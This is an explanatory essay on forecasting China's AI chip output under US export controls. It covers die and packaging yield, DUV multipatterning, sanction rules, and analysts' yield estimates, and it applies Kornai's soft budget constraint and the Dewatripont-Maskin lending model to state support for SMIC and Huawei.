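# How soft budget constraints change forecasts of state-backed AI compute under sanctions

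## AI chips, yield and export controls

An organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone to rescue it if it spends more than it earns, so losses do not limit what it does. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term for the state-owned firms of socialist economies. The idea now matters for forecasting how much AI compute (capacity for training and running AI models) China can build while the United States and its allies restrict sales of the best chips and of the machines that make them. Chinese factories make AI chips on older machines and lose more of them to defects. A private company with such losses would raise its prices, shrink or close, so forecasters often expect low output. They may be wrong if the state covers the losses.

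### From wafer to accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large amount of arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia, the American market leader, began shipping its H100 in 2022, and analysts still compare other accelerators to it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, notes in its study of the Chinese chip designer Huawei that "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device. A finished accelerator contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and the memory that supplies them with data.

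Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across for advanced chips. According to ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for chip-printing machines, the factory then deposits a thin film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive layer called photoresist and projects a pattern onto it (lithography). Next, it etches the pattern into the film and implants ions to change how the silicon conducts. It repeats this cycle layer by layer until the wafer carries a grid of identical dies. Companies that make chips to other firms' designs are called foundries. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest, and SMIC is China's leading one.

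Die yield is the share of dies on a wafer that pass testing. Epoch AI's methodology for its chip component data gives a typical range of 50–85% for advanced processes, with larger dies towards the lower end.

Memory makers meanwhile produce high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, by stacking memory dies. Stacking has its own yield, since one bad layer or joint can spoil the stack. In the packaging step, an assembler sets the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and tests the result. The packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. Epoch AI uses 95–99% for the mature version of TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS. When a package fails, the assembler has to throw away the good logic dies and memory in it. These failures also come late in production, since testing and sawing take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly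 and final testing take about eight more.

A press report that gives a chip's "yield" may be referring to the share of logic dies that pass or the share of packages that work. Multiplying the two gives the combined yield. If 60 of every 100 logic dies pass and 90% of packages work, 54 of the 100 dies end up in a working accelerator, assuming each accelerator uses one die.

Die size matters so much because a single fatal flaw ruins the whole die. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm² and supposes that 70% of the dies work. At the same density of flaws, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, because each has nearly six times the area. AI chip designers want large dies because they hold more arithmetic units, and the printing equipment allows dies of up to about 850 mm². But Huawei has moved to smaller dies. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each,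 and its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because the newer chip depends much more on SMIC.

### Printing a 7 nm chip without EUV

Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, after a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number no longer measures anything on the chip. Around 2014, eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* reported that the naming puzzled even a process manager at Intel. But a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area, so each die can do more computation.

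The wavelength of light a foundry prints with largely determines how densely it can pack transistors. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. With the best available lenses, they can print details as small as about 38 nm in one exposure, according to SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use 13.5 nm light and can print details as small as 13 nm in one exposure.

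A foundry without EUV can still print detail finer than 38 nm by going over the same layer more than once. It can split a dense pattern across several masks, the stencils that carry the design, and print them in turn, placing each set of lines between those already printed. Or it can print widely spaced lines and turn each one into two or four with extra rounds of deposition and etching. Bill Arnold of ASML said these methods can reach 20 nm with doubling and 10 nm with quadrupling, but that they add masks, etch steps, deposition steps, cost and time.

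At 7 nm, DUV requires many more patterning steps than EUV. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives up to 34 steps with DUV and nine with EUV. According to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*, a single EUV patterning cycle replaces three or four DUV cycles. ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, warned in the eeNews Europe interview that some layers might need 13 passes with DUV. ASML had a commercial interest in promoting EUV, and Intel researcher Mark Bohr said at the time that 7 nm was possible without it. Bohr was right that it was feasible. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm chip that SMIC had made on DUV machines.

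The repeated passes take up machine time, so a factory with a fixed number of machines produces fewer wafers a month. One of ASML's current DUV models processes 295 wafers an hour, but if a layer needs four exposures, it finishes that layer on only about 74 wafers an hour. The passes also lower yield. Each new pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it to within a nanometre or two, an accuracy engineers call overlay, and a miss can ruin dies across the wafer. Each added etch or deposition can also introduce a flaw. A subsidy for the chipmaker's losses does not by itself restore wafer output or yield.

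### What the controls block

The first American controls targeted named companies. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling American technology to a listed firm without a licence. It added SMIC in December 2020. American pressure also stopped ASML in 2019 from delivering EUV machines that Chinese customers had already ordered, and Tom's Hardware notes that none has ever been sold to China.

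On 7 October 2022 the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended its restrictions from listed firms to China as a whole. The new rules covered advanced computing chips, the equipment to make them, and supercomputers, as summarised in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised those rules. Since 17 November 2023 the licence requirement for advanced chips has applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this includes their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

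The Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's better DUV machines in late 2023 and extended the requirement to older models in September 2024. Chinese buyers bought heavily between those dates. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that they took 70% of the DUV immersion machines (the most capable DUV type) that ASML sold in 2024. ASML may still service the machines already in China, but it may not improve their overlay or raise their speed by more than 1%.

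The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) then extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but Epoch AI dates the effective end of legal HBM sales to January 2025. The delay mattered because Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

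On 15 January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, a stronger relative of the H100, case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Among other conditions, the rule in the Federal Register limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The Chinese government encourages firms to avoid American chips unless they absolutely need them, and reportedly plans to cap imports, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

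Chinese firms had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which required no shipment to China. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this route. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts online retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems. It also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers.

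Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H100s. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of accelerators, so the rule covers rentals far smaller than those training runs require.

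China's foundries are limited to DUV lithography, however much they can spend. CSIS cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine, partly with parts from older ASML machines. A laboratory machine is far from ready for mass production, and Epoch AI expects no useful supply of Chinese-made advanced lithography machines before 2030.

### From wafers to an amount of compute

A forecast of chip output is a chain of multiplications. Epoch AI's methodology runs it backwards, from accelerators sold to the wafers that they must have used up. Run forwards, with a term for designs that use several dies, it reads:

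*compute = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield × performance per accelerator*

Some round numbers, chosen only for the arithmetic, show how wafers translate into compute. A thousand wafers with room for 140 dies each give 140,000 dies. If half of them work, 70,000 remain, enough for 35,000 accelerators with two dies each. If 90% of the packages work, 31,500 accelerators reach customers. If each performs half as well as an H100, the wafers yield 15,750 H100-equivalents, the unit analysts use to add up different chips.

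Epoch AI calculates the last factor by dividing a chip's rated speed by that of the H100. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version with the faster memory, is rated at about half the H100's speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to reach a smaller share of their rated speed in practice than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. The factor also reflects the disadvantage of DUV a second time, because SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

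Errors in these factors compound because the factors are multiplied together. A forecaster who sets wafers, die yield and packaging yield each 20% too low will predict about half the true output. Forecasters also need to account for the roughly ten weeks between a foundry finishing a logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator that contains it, because part of one year's sales comes from the previous year's wafers.

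The formula covers only logic dies. Each accelerator also needs a full set of memory, which is supplied separately and added during packaging. A country with dies for a million accelerators and HBM for 300,000 can finish only 300,000 of that design, unless its engineers redesign some of them to use another kind of memory, as Huawei appears to have done with one version of the Ascend 950. A complete forecast therefore calculates how many accelerators each input could support and takes the smallest number.

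### Compute made in China and compute its firms can use

Even a perfect figure for Chinese chip production would not show how much compute Chinese firms have, because they can also import accelerators under licence, smuggle them, rent them abroad, or keep using chips from earlier years. Counts of chips made in China or brought into the country exclude those rented abroad, though a Chinese laboratory may train its best model on them.

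Huawei's AI chips have relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the two South Korean makers, Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, and that Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million HBM stacks by the end of that year. These supplies have let Huawei produce well above what Chinese-made memory could support, but Epoch AI models the HBM stockpile as running out during 2026. A forecast that treats 2025 shipments as evidence of China's own manufacturing capacity and extrapolates from them would therefore count foreign parts that China may not be able to replace, while a forecast based only on Chinese wafers and HBM would leave out machines that Chinese firms are using now.

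State money can ease some limits on chip output more than others. Manoj Harjani, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that cost may be less of a barrier when the political stakes are high, citing SMIC's willingness to accept a much lower yield. That explains why SMIC keeps making chips at a loss, but covering the loss on a defective die does not make it work. Increasing output requires more wafers, a better yield, more memory or a better design, and China cannot buy all of these. Buyers outside China have faced a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI found that in 2024 and 2025 American AI firms could get more advanced logic wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, but had to wait for suppliers to build new capacity for packaging and HBM. A forecast therefore has to specify which inputs a state's willingness to pay can increase.

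## The view that low yield keeps output small

Forecasters who expect little from China's AI chip factories often accept that SMIC makes good phone chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) is one example. The firm, which takes chips apart to learn how they were made, had found that SMIC printed Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with DUV machines on N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm process. Its analysts called the Kirin a production-quality chip but judged that N+3 "will not be a viable solution for data center AI chips", because DUV's limits and the newness of the process would mean low yields on dies much larger than a phone chip. They added that China might carry on for national pride, without commercial success.

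In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took the same processor apart for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and their measurements show why N+3 is hard to run. It fits slightly more transistors into a square millimetre than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. To do so, SMIC places the lines of its finest wiring layer 32.5 nm apart, which is too close for double patterning and requires quadruple patterning. TechInsights had earlier expected "significant yield challenges" from this tight wiring, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. A teardown only examines dies that passed their tests, so the analyst has to infer how many the factory threw away.

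The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm². If 70% of such dies work, then at the same defect density about 18% of the Ascend 910C's dies would work, and about 36% of the Ascend 950's smaller dies. The objection is therefore much weaker if Huawei designs smaller dies. TechInsights itself wrote two months later, in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), that smaller dies with advanced packaging would let Chinese firms reach "reasonable yields, large volumes, and commercial viability". Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the Ascend 950's dies on N+3 and that the first version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, so "not viable" cannot mean that nobody will make such chips.

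### Morgan Stanley's forecast

In 2025 the American bank Morgan Stanley cut its forecast for Chinese AI chips because of SMIC's yields. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that the bank expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025 and at most 18,000 by 2027. The bank put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 30% in 2025, rising to 70% by 2027. A wafer has room for 78 of these dies, or 39 two-die Ascend 910C chips.

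The bank cut its forecast of revenue from these chips to 58.5 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for 2025, from 146 billion, and to 136 billion for 2027, from 286.5 billion. Zafar, working from a snippet of the bank's report shared on social media, gave the sums in millions. LongPort gives the bank's 2026 and 2027 figures in billions, which must be right because 58.5 million yuan would buy fewer than 1,200 chips at the bank's figure of 50,000 yuan each.

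Even after the cut, the forecast implied fast growth. If SMIC ran at each forecast rate for a full year, it would make about 2.0 million working dies in 2025 and 11.8 million in 2027, six times as many. Better yield multiplies output by 2.3 and extra wafers by 2.6. The bank later raised the 2027 revenue figure to 180 billion yuan, according to *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips*.

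### Where the yield figures come from

Most published yield figures come from journalists' unnamed sources, and Huawei and SMIC did not respond when Reuters asked about yields in November 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* recounts that the Financial Times spoke to people close to Chinese chip designers in February 2024. Asia Times cited chip engineers on what SMIC might achieve. Reuters' sources described two Huawei chips in a report that The Edge Malaysia (2024) carried and the market research firm TrendForce summarised. A year after its first story, the Financial Times had another figure from industry sources, which TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) reports.

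In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, LaPedus quotes two named analysts who made other estimates. Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen relied on checks with companies in the supply chain. Sam Wang, a consultant, calculated the yields SMIC could achieve on three Huawei chips "with certain assumptions".

| Date | Chip or process | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | SMIC 7 nm | Under a third of TSMC's | Financial Times sources, in Tom's Hardware |
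| February 2024 | SMIC 7 nm; 5 nm | 50%; 30–40% | Engineers' view of what is possible, in Asia Times |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 50% | Reuters sources, in The Edge Malaysia |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Reuters sources, in TrendForce |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | Financial Times sources, in TrendForce |
| Mid-2025 | Huawei phone chips, 7 nm | 60–70% | TD Cowen's supply-chain checks, in LaPedus |
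| Mid-2025 | Phone chip; large AI chip, 7 nm-class | 46%; 25% | Wang's calculation, in LaPedus |
| Mid-2025 | Phone chip; large AI chip, 5 nm-class | 36%; 15% | Wang's calculation, in LaPedus |
| 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% | Morgan Stanley forecast, in Zafar |

Some of these figures contradict each other. A yield under a third of TSMC's has to be below 33%, yet in the same month engineers thought SMIC might reach 50%. Reuters' sources put the 910B's yield at about 50% in 2024, while Morgan Stanley put it at 30% for 2025, although yields normally rise with practice. At 7,000 wafers a month, a 50% yield would give 3.3 million working dies a year, compared with 2.0 million at 30%. Morgan Stanley's forecasts also differ from each other. In the 2025 cut, yield reaches 70% by 2027, but index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips* describes another forecast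 in which it improves to only about 50%.

The yield estimates may also differ because some count single dies and others count the pairs of dies in each 910C. If half of all dies work and Huawei paired them without testing them first, only a quarter of the pairs would work, close to the 20% from Reuters' sources. Chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them, so this may not be the explanation. But a forecaster who multiplies a 20% "yield" by a separate packaging yield could be counting the same losses twice.

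The table's yield estimates for Huawei's AI chips on the 7 nm process in 2024 and 2025 all fall between 20% and 50%. Claims about N+3, which some analysts call a 5 nm process, vary more. TD Cowen thought the yield of its pilot line was below 20% in mid-2025. Wccftech passed on a far higher figure in *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster*, but advised readers to doubt it.

### From low yield to low output

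The argument that low yield limits output has three premises: SMIC's yields on large dies are poor, poor yields push the cost of a working chip above what buyers will pay, and makers that cannot recover their costs do not expand. If all three hold, output stays small.

There is good evidence that large dies yield badly. Every source that compares them with phone chips reports higher yields for phone chips, though the drop in Wang's figures, from 46% to 25%, is much smaller than evenly spread flaws would produce. But this premise describes particular dies at a particular time. The 910C's yield doubled in a year, according to the Financial Times, and Huawei has since cut the size of its dies.

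The claim that buyers will not pay is much weaker. According to the Reuters report, advanced chips need a yield above 70% to be commercially viable. Three months later the Financial Times reported that Huawei's Ascend line had made its first profit at nearly 40%, and that the industry standard for similar chips was 60%. The yield needed for profit depends on the price, and export controls raise the price that Chinese buyers will accept by taking away better chips. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory became more expensive, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production as only 20% to 30% of* (Popa, 2026). Chinese firms have also bought foreign HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

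The evidence is mixed on whether costs limit expansion. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that SMIC gave a fairly small share of its wafers to Ascend dies because phone processors "just make better business sense at this point", which is how a company behaves when it has to watch its costs. By contrast, in October 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced form of HBM, within two months, even though only 20–30% of its chips would be usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader.

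The Chinese government also wants a larger supply of advanced wafers than SMIC's profits on AI chips would justify. According to Nikkei's sources, cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), it aims to raise output at 7 nm and possibly 5 nm from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. This is only a target, but Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong, a rival foundry group, because the government told it to, which a company free to pursue its own profit would be unlikely to do. American Affairs describes pressure on SMIC to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its foreign equipment to the limit.

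SMIC may not need rescuing. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the company's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123.4% higher than a year earlier, on record revenue of $3.19 billion. The AI-related demand that beat SMIC's expectations was for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. A company with profits like these can cover years of losses on accelerators itself.

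### Two meanings of "not commercially viable"

Analysts who call SMIC's large chips "not commercially viable" may be making either of two arguments. The cost argument is that output will be small because low yield makes each working chip too expensive to sell. This argument holds only if the maker faces what economists call a hard budget constraint, meaning that it must cover its costs from its own money and sales or else shrink and close. An analyst in Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024) made the cost argument when he called multi-patterning "less economically viable for high-volume production". Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, pointed out the argument's weakness when the Financial Times asked him about SMIC's plans for 5 nm chips: "If money is no object, then it might happen."

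The capacity argument is that output will be small because low yield uses up scarce wafers, however much buyers pay per chip. On Morgan Stanley's figures for 2025, SMIC's wafers had room for 546,000 AI dies a month. At a 30% yield, 164,000 of those dies work, whereas 382,000 would work at a 70% yield.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910Bs from Huawei but had received fewer than 30,000 by July 2024. Reuters' sources said that low yield had forced Huawei to cut its production targets and delay orders. ByteDance was willing to pay Huawei's price, but Huawei did not have the chips. According to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), 15 Chinese chip designers were competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity by July 2026, and that capacity constrained them more immediately than their ability to design chips did.

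Even careful analysts mix the argument about cost with the argument about output. Patel and colleagues write that one of ASML's DUV models can make 7 nm-class chips, and probably better ones, "if economics (throughput and yield) can be ignored or subsidized". A subsidy can pay for slow production, but it does not make the machine faster.

Low yield would keep China's output of AI chips small only if something also stopped China from adding wafers or moving them from other products. Output is proportional to the number of wafers times the yield, so a factory with a 30% yield can match one with 70% by processing 2.3 times as many wafers. Meeting the government's fivefold target would more than make up that difference. China could also move wafers from phones to AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025,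 over six times the 7,000 that Morgan Stanley expected it to use for AI chips. They add that Huawei could make fewer phone processors with little strategic harm, since other Chinese phone makers can still buy theirs from TSMC.

### Why profit is usually a good guide

In an ordinary market, an unprofitable chip usually stays rare, because profit pays for the next factory and investors do not keep funding a product that loses money. State support removes this constraint while the state keeps paying. Morgan Stanley now holds that policy support can speed up early development but that long-term value depends on commercial competitiveness, according to *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs*. The second point is a warning for shareholders, but someone forecasting chip output two or three years ahead should give more weight to the first.

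Sales also show whether a chip is good. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories use more domestic chips than they did, but still prefer Nvidia's when they can get them. A state can guarantee sales by keeping better chips out or telling firms what to buy, but this does not improve the chips. This reason therefore still partly applies when the state supports chipmakers, and a forecaster can expect more chips but should count less useful compute from each.

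Poor yield can also mean that engineers do not have a process under control, and state support does not change that. Fortune reports that engineers on at least one trial line had to replace Chinese equipment with foreign machines to get reasonable output. If engineers do not know why dies fail, a second production line will probably have the same failures.

But a state can pay for the practice a chipmaker needs to raise its yield. According to TD Cowen's checks, the yield of SMIC's 7 nm phone chips rose from under 40% at their launch in late 2023 to 60–70% in 2025. SMIC will have to repeat much of that work with each new process, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the next one, N+4, to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error.

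## The view that a state that pays any price makes cost irrelevant

Some analysts think the Chinese government will keep paying for chips that no company could make at a profit, so cost is a poor guide to output. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this case in full. It argues that China's leaders have viewed the chip industry "primarily in national security terms, not economic terms" since April 2018, when the United States barred ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American chips. ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. The company was profitable and growing fast, but it could not build its products without those chips, and within months it was close to bankruptcy. It survived because President Trump intervened at Xi Jinping's request.

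Three months after the ban, the newspaper of China's science ministry began a series on 35 technologies that foreign suppliers could cut off, seven of them directly related to chips. In July 2020 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a chip policy known as Document No. 8. Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt, quoted by CSIS, wrote that the central government "essentially advocated unlimited support for semiconductor projects". That September Xi compared the urgency of technological independence with that of China's nuclear weapons programme.

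CSIS concedes that outsiders can rarely be sure how China's leaders reach decisions, because the leaders have learned to be vague in public. Speeches and policy documents also show a government's priorities but not how much it would pay for them. Others who hold this view therefore start from what SMIC has done. In 2024, Harjani wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Are US export controls making China's chip industry more innovative?* that SMIC's move from 7 nm to 5 nm was unsurprising because the company tolerates low yield. Tim Culpan of Bloomberg, quoted in Noahpinion's *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, compared SMIC's use of repeated DUV exposures to an aircraft maker's use of four slower engines when it cannot buy fast ones. The result is inefficient and expensive, but a sanctioned buyer may accept that.

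Harjani also thinks that making 3 nm chips with DUV could be impractical even for a company as determined as SMIC, and that governments can seldom buy innovation. He says SMIC's advanced chips are valuable to Beijing partly because they show that China can defy the controls. But one successful phone is enough to show that, so Beijing's willingness to overpay for the first advanced chips is weak evidence that it would overpay for large volumes of them. Harjani adds that most of the Chinese military's present systems run on older chips, though he expects its demand for AI chips to grow.

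### Three limits on a firm

The theory behind this view is much older than the chip controls. In *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (1979), Kornai described three limits on what a firm can produce, the tightest of which sets its output. A firm cannot use more labour, materials and machine time than it can obtain, sell more than buyers want at the going price, or spend more than the money it already has plus its sales revenue.

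Suppose a chipmaker has enough machines and materials to make 100 wafers a day, customers for 80 and money for 50. It makes 50. If the state covers its losses, the chipmaker makes 80. If the state also buys any wafers that customers don't, it makes 100. More money then can't raise output until the chipmaker obtains more machines or materials. Kornai built his theory of shortage on economies where physical inputs limited output in this way. ZTE was briefly in the same position in 2018, when it had customers and money but no chips.

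To judge whether a firm's budget really limits it, Kornai asked whether the firm closes if its losses continue and whether its investment depends on its own financial results. A firm that survives any loss and expands regardless of its results has a very soft budget.

The survival test is hard to apply to SMIC because the company makes money, so nobody has had to decide whether to save it. There is a little more evidence on growth. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that in February 2023 SMIC said it would add capacity faster even though demand was weakening and the market was oversupplied. That suggests short-term profit was not guiding its investment. But a private company with patient shareholders might also build during a downturn, and SMIC's later profits have made the decision look commercially sensible.

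The tests measure what happens to a firm, but a soft budget constraint is its managers' expectation of a rescue. Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, corrected readers who took any single bailout as proof of a soft budget. The expectation can be mistaken, and a manager may think a rescue is anywhere from impossible to certain. Past rescues, friends in government, and running something the country cannot do without each raise her estimate.

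The Hungarian hospitals that Kornai studied show how the expectation of a bailout forms. The state rescued 38 institutions in 1996, and the number in financial trouble fell. The number then rose again, which Kornai attributed to hospitals counting on another bailout. In 2002 the state rescued 30, including 16 it had rescued in 1996. Kornai's team also followed 42 hospitals that were in trouble in mid-2002. None closed or merged until 2007, when the government became stricter and five did.

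The managers of SMIC and Huawei have strong reasons to expect a rescue, even if their firms have never needed one. Huawei could not easily replace SMIC as its foundry. Huawei leads a group of firms that the government reportedly put at the centre of its drive for chip self-reliance in March 2023. CSIS says this gives Huawei a privileged position to influence policy.

### Why a rescuer keeps paying

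Early explanations of soft budgets were mostly political. Governments wanted to avoid unemployment, and Maskin (1996) notes that the socialist states of Eastern Europe were committed in principle to full employment. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) gives a more general account. In its definition, the rescuer would rather not promise support in advance, but once the organisation is in trouble, the rescuer prefers paying to letting it fail. The organisation can foresee this and spends accordingly.

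*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) uses a simple model to show that a rescuer can end up in this position even if it cares only about profit. A manager with no money of her own asks a bank to finance a project that costs 1. A good project is complete after one period, but a bad one then needs another 1 to finish. The manager knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has lent.

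Suppose a bad project needs two payments of 1 from the bank and returns 1.5 once it is complete. The bank would lose 0.5, so it would have refused at the start had it known the project was bad. But it finds out only after the first payment is gone. It would then lose 1 if it stopped, but only 0.5 if it made the second payment. So it pays, although it may have threatened not to.

The same thing happens whenever the return lies between 1 and 2. If the return is below 1, the bank does better to abandon the project, and if it is above 2, the project would have been worth financing anyway.

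The manager's incentives explain why bad projects get started. She gains perks, experience and reputation from a finished project, but loses out if the bank stops it halfway. If she gains 0.3 from finishing and loses 0.6 from being stopped, she will apply only when she thinks the chance of a rescue is above two-thirds. This illustrates Kornai's point that softness is a matter of degree. She would not apply if she believed the bank's threat to stop the project. Dewatripont and Maskin add that even the threat of jail may not convince her, since the bank may need her to finish the job.

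The bank may lend even though it foresees all this, because it cannot tell good applicants from bad. If good projects return 1.3, the bank gains 0.3 on each good project and loses 0.5 on each bad one, so lending to everybody is profitable as long as more than five in eight applicants have good projects.

Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the money between lenders can make the threat credible. In their model, a bank can supervise a bad project to raise the chance that it pays off. Suppose the finished project is worth either 4 or nothing, and supervision gives it a 75% chance of success. The project then returns 3 on average, and if supervision costs 1.5, the bank is left with the 1.5 used above.

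Now suppose the first bank has only 1 to lend, so a second bank has to provide the rest. The second bank cannot see how well the first has supervised the project. If it assumes a 75% chance of success, it will ask for 1.33 out of the 4, to get its 1 back on average. But the first bank then keeps only 2.67 from a success, so it supervises less. If the cost of supervision rises with the square of the chance of success, that chance falls to 50%. The second bank expects this and asks for 2, which lowers the chance to 37.5%, so the second bank asks for even more. No terms work for both banks, and the project stops. Managers who foresee this do not bring bad projects to the bank.

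A state that controls all credit is in the position of the model's single bank, but China's chip money comes from several sources. Local governments carry much of the cost, and CSIS counted 15 local chip funds alongside the national one. In the model, separate funds impose discipline because the second lender can refuse. But Document No. 8 told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the industry, according to Cheung, Naughton and Hagt. Local funds with those instructions are less free to refuse, so dividing the funding probably hardens Chinese chipmakers' budget constraints less than it would in the model.

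The model also shows why a soft budget can be useful. When Dewatripont and Maskin added projects that were slow but very profitable, small lenders did not finance them, for the same reason they dropped bad ones. Large lenders financed both kinds, and in some cases the profits on the slow, good projects more than made up for the losses on the bad ones. Learning to run a new chip process may be a slow, good project, since some early losses are needed to improve the yield later. But when the losses appear, outsiders may not be able to tell it from a bad project.

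### Rescues, fixed subsidies and strategic purchases

A state can spend heavily on an industry without softening the firms' budgets. Maskin defines a budget as soft when a firm can extract a larger subsidy afterwards than the government judged efficient beforehand, whatever the size of the original subsidy.

Suppose a state pays a chipmaker 20 for every working chip. Each chip sells for 140 and costs 150 to make, so the firm earns 10. If yield falls and the cost rises to 180, the firm loses 20 on each chip. It has to improve, shrink or close if the subsidy is fixed, but under a soft budget the state raises the payment to 40 or more.

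China's tax breaks for chipmakers are fixed subsidies. Document No. 8 exempts some of them from profit tax for up to ten years. Since September 2023 they have also been able to deduct 120% of their research and development costs from their taxable income, CSIS reports. The government set these terms in advance, and a firm has to earn taxable profits to benefit, so a chipmaker that loses money on every wafer still needs cash from elsewhere.

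Kornai (1998) argued in *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory* that regulated prices do not always soften a firm's budget. He called his subject a theory of exit, meaning how organisations end. Looking only at how much the Chinese government spends on chips therefore leaves out his main concern, which here is whether failing chipmakers close.

In strategic purchasing, the state decides in advance to pay more than the market price for something it values. After the ZTE ban, Chinese technology companies used extraordinary government financing to buy far more chips and chipmaking machines than they needed at the time, in case the United States tightened its controls. Industry executives told CSIS they called these customers "non-market demand". This was not a rescue, because no supplier or buyer was failing. The extra purchases proved valuable. CSIS thinks SMIC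 built up a large stock of machines, and possibly spare parts, that it could draw on after the controls tightened.

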